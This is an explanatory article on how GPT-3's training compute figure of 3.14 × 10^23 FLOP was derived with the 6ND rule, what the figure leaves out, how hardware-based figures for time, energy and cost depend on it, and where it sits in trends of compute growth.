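# GPT-3's training compute: the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP figure, how it was calculated and how it is used

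## What the figure counts and how it is calculated

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI, an American AI company, described in May 2020. Training it took about 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with a fractional part. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) listed this total in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where it is the largest in a table of 17 models. They calculated it rather than measuring it on the hardware. They multiplied the number of adjustable values in the model by the amount of text it processed, then by six.

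GPT-3 takes in up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It is a transformer, a neural network that represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and then a feed-forward step transforms each list separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each list has 12,288 numbers (the model's width). It has roughly 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, using Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

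### Totals and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, and multiplying speed by time gives a total number of operations. The other unit in the appendix, the petaflop/s-day, is the number of operations that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

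The abbreviation "FLOPS" causes trouble because people use it both for the total and for the speed. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Avoid the abbreviation "FLOPs", use "FLOP" or "FLOP/s" instead*, contains a good specimen. Someone in an AI chat group had written that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that GPT-3 needed about 10^23 "flops", ten million times more, and wondered why human-level AI had not arrived. But the brain's number is a speed and GPT-3's is a total. Dividing one by the other gives ten million seconds, so on these numbers a brain would get through GPT-3's training arithmetic in around 100 days. (With 3.14 × 10^23 in place of the rounded 10^23, it would need about a year.)

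The total also depends on whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two. Chips usually carry out the pair as a single instruction, and some software counts it as one operation, which would make GPT-3's total 1.57 × 10^23. Brown and colleagues count two. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI training runs, also counts two, because chip makers do so when they state peak speeds. The guide rounds the petaflop/s-day up to 10^20 FLOP, which is accurate enough for order-of-magnitude estimates but would turn GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days into 3,140.

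### The GPT-3 row of the table

The calculation in the appendix table runs from right to left. Here are the columns in that order, with the largest version of T5, an earlier Google model, for comparison.

| Column | GPT-3 | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of parameters active for each token | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Forward-pass FLOP per active parameter per token | 2 | 1 |
| Multiplier for the backward pass | 3 | 3 |
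| FLOP per parameter per token | 6 | 3 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Parameters | 174,600 million | 11,000 million |
| Total FLOP | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3.30 × 10^22 |
| Total in petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 382 |

T5 has two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and Brown and colleagues reckon that each token uses only half of the parameters. GPT-3 has no such division, so every token uses all of them. (The 1 in T5's second row looks like a slip in the labelling. By the table's own caption an active parameter costs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2, and the halving seems to be in the 1 already. In GPT-3's row nothing hangs on this.)

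The forward pass is the run from input text to prediction. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change to make the prediction better, and it costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Together they cost three forward passes, hence the multiplier of 3, and 2 × 3 gives 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token. The rest is multiplication:

174.6 × 10^9 parameters × 300 × 10^9 tokens × 6 = 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP

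Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A machine that kept up 10^15 FLOP/s without a break would need ten years.

Brown and colleagues call the result approximate, and they leave out part of the attention step to keep the calculation simple. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a study of how to design a large open model, warns that researchers always estimate training compute rather than measure it directly, and that their practices vary widely.

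### Why the factor is six

Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, and one very small matrix is enough to show where the six comes from. Suppose that part of a layer turns a list of two numbers, x1 and x2, into a list of three, y1, y2 and y3. This takes a grid of 2 × 3 = 6 weights, the parameters that do the multiplying. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

y1 = x1 × w11 + x2 × w21

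and likewise for y2 and y3. Every weight enters one multiplication, and the product then goes into a sum, which costs one addition. Six weights therefore cost 12 FLOP. (Strictly speaking, adding up two products takes one addition and not two, so the exact count here is 9. In GPT-3's weight matrices the sums run over 12,288 products or more, and the difference vanishes.)

The backward pass starts from the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the actual next token, and works back through the layers. When it reaches our small matrix, it has already computed three gradients, g1, g2 and g3. Each is the rate at which the loss changes as one of the matrix's outputs changes. The backward pass then uses these gradients in two calculations.

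The layer below needs gradients for its own outputs, which are the inputs x1 and x2 here. (The usual name for such intermediate values is activations.) The gradient for x1 is

g1 × w11 + g2 × w12 + g3 × w13

Each weight again enters one multiplication and one addition, so both inputs together cost another 12 FLOP.

Training adjusts the weights, so it also needs a gradient for each one. For w11, this takes one multiplication, x1 × g1, and one addition to put the result into a running total over all the tokens in the batch. Doing this for all six weights adds 12 FLOP, which brings the total to 36 FLOP for one token, or six per weight per token.

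*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, a textbook written at Google DeepMind, shows that the same count holds for a matrix of any size, with two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Updating the weights takes a few more operations per parameter, but only once per batch. GPT-3's full batches held 3.2 million tokens, so the updates add a negligible amount to the total.

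### Where the rule and the parameter count come from

The rule is a few months older than GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January of that year, studied how the performance of language models improves with size, data and compute, and for this they needed a quick way to work out compute for a great many training runs. All ten of them were later among the GPT-3 paper's authors. Their formula is

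C ≈ 6 × N × B × S

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters, B the batch size in tokens and S the number of training steps. Batch size times steps is simply the number of tokens that pass through the model. Most later writers call that number D and shorten the formula to C ≈ 6ND, the 6ND rule.

Kaplan and colleagues also give a formula for N. Each layer of a standard transformer has about 12 × width² parameters: four times width² in the attention matrices and eight times width² in the feed-forward ones. For GPT-3 this gives

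12 × 96 × 12,288² = 173.9 billion

which falls short of the 174.6 billion in the table. The missing part is the embeddings, the tables that turn a token and its position into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If GPT-3 has the same one, its vocabulary table holds 50,257 × 12,288 numbers, or 0.62 billion. The 2,048 positions add 0.03 billion. The sum is 174.6 billion, so the figure of 3.14 × 10^23 includes the embeddings.

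The parameter counts in the table include embeddings. This is easiest to check with GPT-3 Small, the smallest model in the family, because embeddings make up a much larger share of a small model's parameters. GPT-3 Small has 12 layers of width 768, which comes to 85 million parameters without embeddings. With them it has 125 million, which is the number in the table.

Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of N because this made their trends cleaner. Brown and colleagues do the same in their graph of loss against compute, but not in the appendix. Without embeddings, GPT-3's total is about 3.13 × 10^23 FLOP. It makes sense to count the vocabulary table once, as the appendix in effect does. Looking up a token in the table takes no arithmetic, but in the design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the model uses the same table again to turn its last list of numbers into a score for each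 token in the vocabulary. This second step is an ordinary matrix multiplication, which takes six FLOP per weight. The appendix also counts the position table without a good reason, but that table is too small to matter.

A third value, 3.15 × 10^23, comes from rounding the parameters to 175 billion before multiplying. Many sources, including *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), use 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. The reference site behind aitower's *Compute FLOPs* lists 3.14 × 10^23 as GPT-3's total, but the same row of its table includes a calculation that gives 3.15 × 10^23. The choice among the three values should not matter, because they are within one percent of each other and the factor of six is itself an approximation.

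### Tokens processed, not tokens collected

A mistake about D causes a much larger error. D is the number of tokens the model processed during training, counting repeats, so it can be smaller or larger than the number of tokens in the dataset. OpenAI assembled 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 from five sources and used the text it judged to be better more often.

| Source | Tokens in the dataset (billions) | Times seen in training | Tokens processed (billions) |
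|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered web pages | 410 | 0.44 | 180 |
| WebText2, pages linked from Reddit | 19 | 2.9 | 55 |
| Books1 | 12 | 1.9 | 23 |
| Books2 | 55 | 0.43 | 24 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3.4 | 10 |

The first two columns of numbers are from Brown and colleagues, and the last is the product of those two. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of Common Crawl. Each token takes six FLOP per parameter every time it is processed, so the calculation includes 10 billion Wikipedia tokens although the dataset holds only 3 billion.

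The last column adds up to 292 billion tokens, not 300 billion. Most of the gap seems to come from WebText2. Brown and colleagues give it a weight of 22% in the training mix, which would be 66 billion tokens, but 2.9 passes over its 19 billion tokens make only 55 billion. The calculation uses 300 billion, the total they state several times.

Using the size of the dataset for D would give 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is two-thirds too high. It is easy to confuse dataset size with the number of tokens processed in training. An archived copy of *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview by the cloud-computing company Lambda, gives the number of training tokens as 499 billion. The version now on Lambda's site gives 300 billion, with a breakdown by source that matches the last column above. The notation may have added to the confusion, because in Kaplan and colleagues' paper D is the size of the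 dataset and the number of tokens processed is B × S.

### Where the rule needs changing

The rule is still commonly used. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) taught it in a University of Washington lecture in March 2026, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used it that July in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Shen and colleagues trained language models of up to a billion parameters on records of human chess games, and used the rule to compare the compute used in this first stage with the compute used in later ones. They justify the rule on the grounds that their models are dense, meaning that every token uses all the parameters outside the embeddings, and that most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Both are also true of GPT-3.

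When a later stage of training uses reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, the factor of six no longer covers all the compute. The model writes answers to the puzzles, and training rewards the correct ones. Writing the answers takes a forward pass, which uses two FLOP per parameter per token. Running them through a fixed reference copy of the model uses another two, and training on them uses the usual six. The total is ten FLOP per parameter per token, or eight without the reference copy.

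For a mixture-of-experts model, N must count only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token, because each token passes through only a few of the model's many feed-forward blocks. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies 6ND to fifteen models, including Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a total about thirty times as high.

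The same list includes Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model with about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Its training total is larger than GPT-3's, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. The rule applies to this model unchanged, but a model's size can't be inferred from its training total alone.

6ND leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another in the attention step. This compute grows with the square of the text's length, so estimates for models trained on very long texts need an extra term. For sequences of a million tokens, it is the largest part of the total, even in models with trillions of parameters, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to counting compute. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that it exceeds the rest of the compute once sequences are longer than about eight times the model's width. For a model as wide as GPT-3,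 that would be about 98,000 tokens, and GPT-3 trained on sequences of 2,048.

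## What the figure leaves out, and whether hardware data confirm it

The 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP figure covers only GPT-3's training run and omits some of that run's arithmetic. For example, it leaves out the comparison of tokens in the attention step, which Brown and colleagues say typically accounts for less than 10% of the compute for the models in their table.

For GPT-3 it makes up far less. Kaplan and colleagues put the cost of this work in the forward pass at

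2 × layers × context length × width

FLOP per token, where the context length is the number of tokens the model takes in at once. For GPT-3 this is

2 × 96 × 2,048 × 12,288 = 4.8 billion

In the forward pass, the parameters account for 2 × 174.6 billion, or 349 billion, FLOP per token, and attention adds another 1.4%. The backward pass increases the FLOP for parameters and attention by the same factor, so the percentage doesn't change.

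The 1.4% figure is for software that skips the comparisons GPT-3 doesn't use. Each token in GPT-3 can attend only to the tokens before it (causal masking), which on average make up half of the context. Software that makes all the comparisons and then discards those with later tokens does twice the work, which raises the addition to 2.8%. However, every second layer of GPT-3 is "sparse", meaning that each token attends only to tokens near it. If attention in those layers took no compute at all, the 1.4% would fall to 0.7%.

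Attention takes a larger share of compute in narrow models. The same formula gives 15% for GPT-3 Small (125 million parameters) and 14% for GPT-3 Medium (about 350 million), before any saving from the sparse layers. The 10% limit is therefore doubtful for the two smallest GPT-3 models, but the omission hardly matters for the largest.

### Activations computed twice

Another omission could be much larger. The backward pass reuses the activations from the forward pass, and keeping all of them in memory takes a lot of space. Training software can instead throw most of them away and run each layer forward again when the backward pass reaches it. This costs one more forward pass, or two more FLOP per parameter per token, and the factor goes from six to eight:

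8 × 174.6 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used recomputation for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues say they split the model across many chips to avoid running out of memory, and they credit one author with memory optimisations for training in half precision, but they don't mention recomputation. It would have been a natural choice, since each V100 had at most 32 gigabytes of memory, though this is a guess.

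The 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP figure is better for comparing how much training two models received, because recomputation repeats calculations without changing the trained model. Estimates of how long the chips ran or how much electricity they used need the 4.2 × 10^23 figure, which counts every operation the chips carried out.

### Work outside the final run

Most people count only the run that produced a model as its training compute. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The appendix figures for these runs add up to 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14% of the compute used for the largest model.

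The amount of compute used for experiments and failed runs is unknown. There was probably no second full run, since Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test material in the training data but write that retraining was not feasible because of the cost. Evidence on smaller experiments comes from other projects. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) mentions an automated search for fast models in which the exploration took about as much compute as the final training. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) estimates that ablations (runs that test one design choice at a time), smaller baseline models and downtime roughly doubled the total cost of OPT-175B, a model that Meta built to match GPT-3. Meta's announcement of the model, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, says that research and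 development can in some cases take ten times the resources of the final run.

| Left out of 3.14 × 10^23 | FLOP | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between tokens | 0.04 to 0.09 × 10^23 | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Recomputed activations, if OpenAI used them | 1.05 × 10^23 | 33% |
| Seven smaller GPT-3 models | 0.44 × 10^23 | 14% |
| Experiments and failed runs | unknown | perhaps 100% or more, judging by other projects |

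Only the top two rows cover compute from the training run itself that the figure leaves out. The other rows are part of the whole project's compute, so it is a mistake to quote 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP as the project's total.

### Where the 14.8 days come from

A hardware record would be a good check on all this. The usual way to get a total from hardware is the GPU-time method, which multiplies the number of chips (GPUs, or graphics processing units) by the running time, by the peak speed of a chip and by the utilisation, the share of the peak that the chip reaches in practice. People often quote a record of this kind for GPT-3: 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days. At 24.6 teraFLOP/s per chip, this gives

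10,000 × 14.8 × 86,400 × 24.6 × 10^12 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The agreement is almost perfect, and it means nothing. The 14.8 days come from Patterson and colleagues, a team from Google and Berkeley, who explain in an appendix how they got them. They took the total of 3.14 × 10^23 from the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI told them that a V100 ran GPT-3 at 24.6 teraFLOP/s. An Nvidia press release suggested that OpenAI had used 10,000 chips. Then they divided:

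3.14 × 10^23 / (10,000 × 24.6 × 10^12) = 1.28 million seconds, or 14.8 days

Multiplying back returns the number that went in. A total of twice the size would have produced 29.5 days and agreed just as well.

(A footnote in the same paper lists the total FLOP among the things OpenAI "measured". The appendix is clearer: the total is simply the published figure.)

The chip count is the least well supported of the three inputs. Patterson and colleagues chose 10,000 because they needed a number for their table, and they note that 1,000 chips for 20 weeks would have given the same result. Brown and colleagues write that they trained on "part of" Microsoft's cluster. If the whole cluster had 10,000 V100s, the run used fewer and took longer.

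The only hardware figure here is the speed, 24.6 teraFLOP/s per V100. The chip's peak is 125 teraFLOP/s, so utilisation was about 20%. That is plausible for a model spread over many chips, but the speed alone cannot confirm the total training compute.

The chip-time estimate also depends on what the 24.6 teraFLOP/s counts. Engineers often calculate such a speed by measuring how many tokens the system processes per second and multiplying by the FLOP per token from a formula. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 24.6 teraFLOP/s would be about 23 tokens per second per chip. If the speed was calculated this way, the chip time is right even if OpenAI recomputed activations, because the same FLOP per token is used for both the total compute and the speed, and cancels out. But if the 24.6 includes recomputed operations, the chips had to perform 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP at that speed, which would have taken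 10,000 of them almost 20 days.

### Energy and cost

GPT-3's best-known energy figure, 1,287 megawatt-hours, has the same origin. Patterson and colleagues multiply the chip time by the average power per chip and by the data centre's overhead for cooling and power delivery. OpenAI gave them 330 watts per chip, including memory, fans and the rest of the system, and an overhead factor of 1.10. The number of chips drops out:

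3.14 × 10^23 / (24.6 × 10^12) seconds × 330 watts × 1.10 = 1,287 megawatt-hours

The last digit of the energy figure shows how it was calculated, because the rounded 14.8 days would give 1,289 megawatt-hours and only the unrounded quotient gives 1,287. Multiplying this energy by 0.429 kilograms of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, the average for US electricity, gives the 552 tonnes that many writers quote as GPT-3's emissions. If the chips did recompute activations and the 24.6 figure includes this work, the energy would be a third higher, or about 1,700 megawatt-hours.

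*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimates the training emissions of 5,227 open models, starting from FLOP where developers have published no energy data. It sensibly adds a factor for restarts and debugging, but in its formula low utilisation lowers a chip's power draw as much as its speed, so utilisation cancels out. GPT-3's V100s ran at a fifth of their peak speed, but their power draw did not fall in proportion. Each drew 330 watts including its share of the system's power, more than the 300 watts for which Nvidia rates the chip alone. With a V100's peak speed and rated power, and the same overhead of 1.10, the formula gives GPT-3 about 230 megawatt-hours before the factor for restarts, less than a fifth of the usual figure.

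The choice of speed has the same effect on estimates of chip time, which people often state in GPU-years (one chip running for one year). Every row below except the last starts from 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Speed per V100 | Where the speed comes from | GPU-years | Cost at $1.48 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 teraFLOP/s | Peak speed, Carbontracker | 77 | $1.0 million |
| 28 teraFLOP/s | Lambda | 355 | $4.6 million |
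| 24.6 teraFLOP/s | OpenAI, for GPT-3 itself | 405 | $5.2 million |
| 24.6 teraFLOP/s, with recomputation | The same, for 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 540 | $7.0 million |

The estimate of 77 GPU-years comes from Anthony and colleagues (2020), who developed Carbontracker, a tool for predicting the energy use of training runs. The estimate assumes that the chips always run at peak speed, which no large training run achieves. Lambda's overview of GPT-3, the source of the much-quoted $4.6 million cost, also calls its speed of 28 teraFLOP/s theoretical, but this is the V100's speed without the special matrix multiplication circuits that account for its higher peak. It happens to be close to the speed OpenAI reported.

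Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied how models like GPT-3 spread, estimated the cost at about $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. Lambda's estimate falls just below that range. The difference in speed explains little of the gap, since going from 355 to 405 GPU-years adds only about $0.6 million. Most of the gap must come from the hourly price. Lambda used the lowest price it could find for chips reserved for three years, about $1.48 an hour. A total of $12 million over 405 GPU-years is about $3.40 an hour, close to what the large cloud companies charged for a V100 without a long commitment. What OpenAI paid Microsoft is not public, so neither estimate uses the actual price. Neither is evidence for the FLOP total, because both depend on it.

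### Totals that start from the hardware

For Google's own models, Patterson and colleagues calculate total compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time and the speed per chip, which they measured with an internal profiling tool. One of these models, T5, trained on 512 of Google's chips for 20 days at 45.6 teraFLOP/s each, which comes to about 4.05 × 10^22 FLOP. In the GPT-3 paper's table, Brown and colleagues give 3.30 × 10^22 FLOP for T5's largest version, calculated from parameters and tokens.

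The hardware total for T5 is 23% higher than the total calculated from parameters and tokens. Attention and any recomputation would both raise the hardware total, and the assumption that each token uses half of T5's parameters is rough. Neither total was derived from the other, so the comparison is a useful check, although it covers only one model, whose design differs from GPT-3's. It suggests that this kind of calculation can give a total about a fifth too low, but it shows no sign of an error by a factor of two.

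OPT-175B is much closer to GPT-3. It has the same 96 layers, width of 12,288 and context of 2,048 tokens, and Meta published a logbook of the run. Here too, the size of the corpus is easy to confuse with the number of tokens processed. Zhang and colleagues report a corpus of roughly 180 billion tokens, but they planned for the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch changes the parameters, to decline over 300 billion tokens. Training on that many tokens would take the model through the corpus about one and two-thirds times.

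Meta's compute total shows that its model processed 300 billion tokens in training and that 180 billion is the size of the corpus. *OPT 175B*, a page of notes on the training run, cites an update from Meta that puts the total at 4.30 × 10^23 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives less than this for either token count: 1.9 × 10^23 for 180 billion and 3.1 × 10^23 for 300 billion. Replacing the six with eight to account for recomputation gives 4.2 × 10^23 for 300 billion tokens, and adding 2.8% for attention, with no saving from causal masking, brings this to 4.3 × 10^23. Because the match is so close, Meta's total is almost certainly a calculation, like OpenAI's, and so can't serve as the hardware test.

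The test has to use hardware data and training time. Zhang and colleagues used 992 A100s, the successor to the V100, and reached up to 147 teraFLOP/s on each. Their run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although Susan Zhang, who worked on it, has said it took 56 days.

| OPT-175B | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6ND, 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| The same, with recomputation and attention | 4.3 × 10^23 |
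| 992 chips at 147 teraFLOP/s for 56 days without a pause | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| The same for 63 days | 7.9 × 10^23 |

The hardware could have done much more computation than the calculated totals. At 147 teraFLOP/s, 992 chips would need 34 days for 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so they must have spent the equivalent of 22 to 29 days idle, repeating lost work or running below their best speed. A similar calculation in *OPT 175B* gives an uptime of 52% to 59%.

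That is low, but the record of the run makes it believable. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures, and they estimate more than 70 automatic ones. The team had to remove over 100 machines from the cluster. Several times the loss shot up, and the team resumed training from an earlier saved copy of the model with a lower learning rate. The chips then processed some text a second time, and 6ND with 300 billion tokens does not count that repeated computation.

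This is a loose test of the rule. It would have revealed an estimate three times too high, but not one 50% off in either direction, because nobody has published how many hours the chips spent on productive training. The 147 teraFLOP/s figure, like OpenAI's 24.6 teraFLOP/s, may also rest on a formula for FLOP per token.

If GPT-3's training run had lost time at the same rate as OPT-175B's, 10,000 V100s would have needed between 24 and 27 days rather than 14.8. OPT-175B was trained on a different cluster, and OpenAI may have had fewer failures. But 14.8 days is the time for a run in which every chip works without interruption, and the 1,287 megawatt-hours likewise exclude electricity for chips that were waiting or repeating work.

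## The figure in Epoch AI's dataset and in estimates of compute growth

GPT-3's total is also one point on graphs of how training compute has grown. Much of the data for these graphs comes from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of more than 3,700 models. *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes how Epoch fills in the compute totals. Epoch uses the developer's reported total if there is one. If not, it counts operations from the model's design and data where it can, which for a language model means using 6ND again. Otherwise it uses the GPU-time method, which usually requires guessing the utilisation.

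Epoch's worked example for ImageGPT, a model that generates images, shows how much the guess about utilisation can matter. OpenAI trained ImageGPT in the same year as GPT-3 and on the same type of chip, and reported roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch assumes 30% utilisation and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At the 24.6 teraFLOP/s that OpenAI gave for GPT-3, the same chip time comes to 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third less.

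No such guess is needed for GPT-3, because Brown and colleagues reported its compute, parameters and tokens. Epoch's rules grade a model with all three as "Confident", the best of three grades, which means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the recorded one. The factor is ten for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". For GPT-3, a factor of three gives a range from 1.0 × 10^23 to 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP. This is wider than necessary, since even recomputation, the largest possible omission from the run itself, would add only a third.

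Epoch copies reported totals, so its database is not an independent source for GPT-3's total, nor would the derived training time of 14.8 days be one. A growth estimate also needs a date, and Epoch AI's page for the model, *GPT-3 175B (davinci)*, gives 28 May 2020.

### Was it the largest training run?

Among language models, yes, but by less than the GPT-3 paper suggests. The appendix table compares GPT-3 with T5 and two older families of Google and Facebook models, and the runner-up, T5-11B, has about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The closest rival is missing from the table. Google had presented Meena, a chatbot, in January 2020, and Patterson and colleagues put its training at 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 took 2.8 times as much. (Meena's total comes from hardware. If it is as high relative to a 6ND count as T5's was, GPT-3's lead is nearer 3.4 times.)

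The answer is less clear among all AI systems. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists the systems that Epoch believes took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The first two are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so 6ND doesn't apply to it, and the estimates of its compute differ.

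Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, cite an analysis in which GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which would put AlphaGo Zero at about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Their own data suggest a higher figure. The trend line they fit to seven very large systems from late 2015 to the end of 2017, most of them DeepMind's Go programs, ends at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is GPT-3's level. They also report that two methods of estimating the same system's compute can differ by about a factor of two. With errors of that size, we can't tell which of the two runs was larger. GPT-3's run was the largest for a language model, but these estimates don't support calling it the largest for any kind of system.

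### Growth up to GPT-3

This matters because AlphaGo Zero comes at the end of one well-known trend and the start of another. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the largest training runs since 2012. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) summarises their result as a 300,000-fold increase in compute, doubling every 3.4 months, based on about 15 data points.

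AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months later. At OpenAI's rate, compute should have grown in that time by

2^(31 / 3.4) ≈ 550 times

The compute used in the largest training run grew only 1.5 times from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, according to Lyzhov (2021). In the forum post *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov argues that the trend ended just as OpenAI published it, counting about ten doublings of the largest run between 2015 and 2018 and less than one between 2018 and 2021. Lyzhov estimates that returning to the trend would have required an experiment about 100 times the size of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That multiple looks too low. If the trend line starts at AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 was already about 370 times below it on release, and Lyzhov was writing almost a year later, when the line was higher still. A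 larger gap would strengthen Lyzhov's argument that the trend had ended.

Sevilla and colleagues collected far more data, covering 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, and found that compute doubled about every six months from 2010 on. That rate describes notable systems in general, most of them much smaller than the record holders. The team fit separate trends for the largest systems. The last column below shows what each doubling time would imply for the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

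| Fit | Doubling time | Implied growth in 31 months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 550 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 46 times |
| The same, record-setting systems from 2016, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 7.5 months | 18 times |
| The same, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 8.5 months | 13 times |
| The same, large-scale systems from late 2015 | 9.9 months | 9 times |
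| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 53 months | 1.5 times |

Even the slowest fitted trend predicts six times the actual growth. AlphaGo Zero was very large for its time, so a trend is too steep if it ends there and too flat if it starts there.

Joining the two periods removes most of the conflict. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase runs from AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, and takes about 62 months at 3.4 months per doubling. Compute then grew another 1.5 times over the next 31 months, for a total of 450,000 times in 93 months, or one doubling every five months. When Sevilla and colleagues restrict their own data to OpenAI's period, they get a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. So OpenAI's arithmetic was fine for those years, and the conflict came from extending the trend beyond them.

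### Leaving out AlphaGo

Sevilla and colleagues include the AlphaGo systems in the large-scale group in their main analysis. They exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero only in an appendix on record-setting systems, which each used more compute than any earlier system. The doubling time from 2016 to 2022 is 7.5 months without these two systems and, with them, 8.5 months according to the appendix's table but one year according to the accompanying text.

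There are decent reasons for leaving them out. Game-playing systems show no clear growth trend, and the confidence interval for their growth is wide enough to include a decline. Rahman and colleagues find no later game-playing system above 10^23 FLOP, so the field didn't continue DeepMind's work on Go at that scale. Sevilla and colleagues also suggest that such projects may be a separate category of flagship, citing a cost estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero against $4.6 million for GPT-3. This last argument is weak because the two runs were of similar size, so most of the cost difference must come from the assumed price of an operation, and because Sevilla and colleagues name GPT-3 as a possible flagship too.

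The case against removing two of the highest points from a study of records is that it goes against the rule used elsewhere in the paper. There, Sevilla and colleagues remove only systems with unusually low compute, because they are interested in the ones that push the boundary. Removing the two points raises the share of variation the fit explains from 66% to 93%, but dropping the points furthest from a line usually improves the fit.

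Excluding the AlphaGo systems seems justified for estimating how fast compute grew in the line of work that led to GPT-3 and its successors, but it isn't justified for estimating how fast compute grew in the largest runs of any kind. The exclusion makes little difference to the estimate here. Doubling times of 7.5 and 8.5 months correspond to growth of 3.0 and 2.7 times a year, and with the AlphaGo systems included, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

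### Growth since GPT-3

After GPT-3, the compute used in large training runs grew faster than that. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, includes estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025). Grok 3's estimate is the highest on the list.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 | Growth per year since the row above |
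|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 | |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 times | 4.5 times |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,465 times | 5.0 times |

Over the whole period, this is growth of about 4.7 times a year, or a doubling every 5.4 months. This matches Epoch's figure of 4 to 5 times a year for frontier models (the most advanced of their time), as expected, since the numbers come from the same database. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues used a rate of 4 times a year to predict that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year. Grok 3 did so, by Epoch's estimate, about seven weeks after the year ended.

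The growth rate here also depends on the starting point. GPT-3 came at the end of the flat stretch that Lyzhov noticed, so growth measured from that low point looks fast. From AlphaGo Zero (2.1 × 10^23 FLOP) to Grok 3, compute grew only about 2.9 times a year.

### Why later totals are less certain

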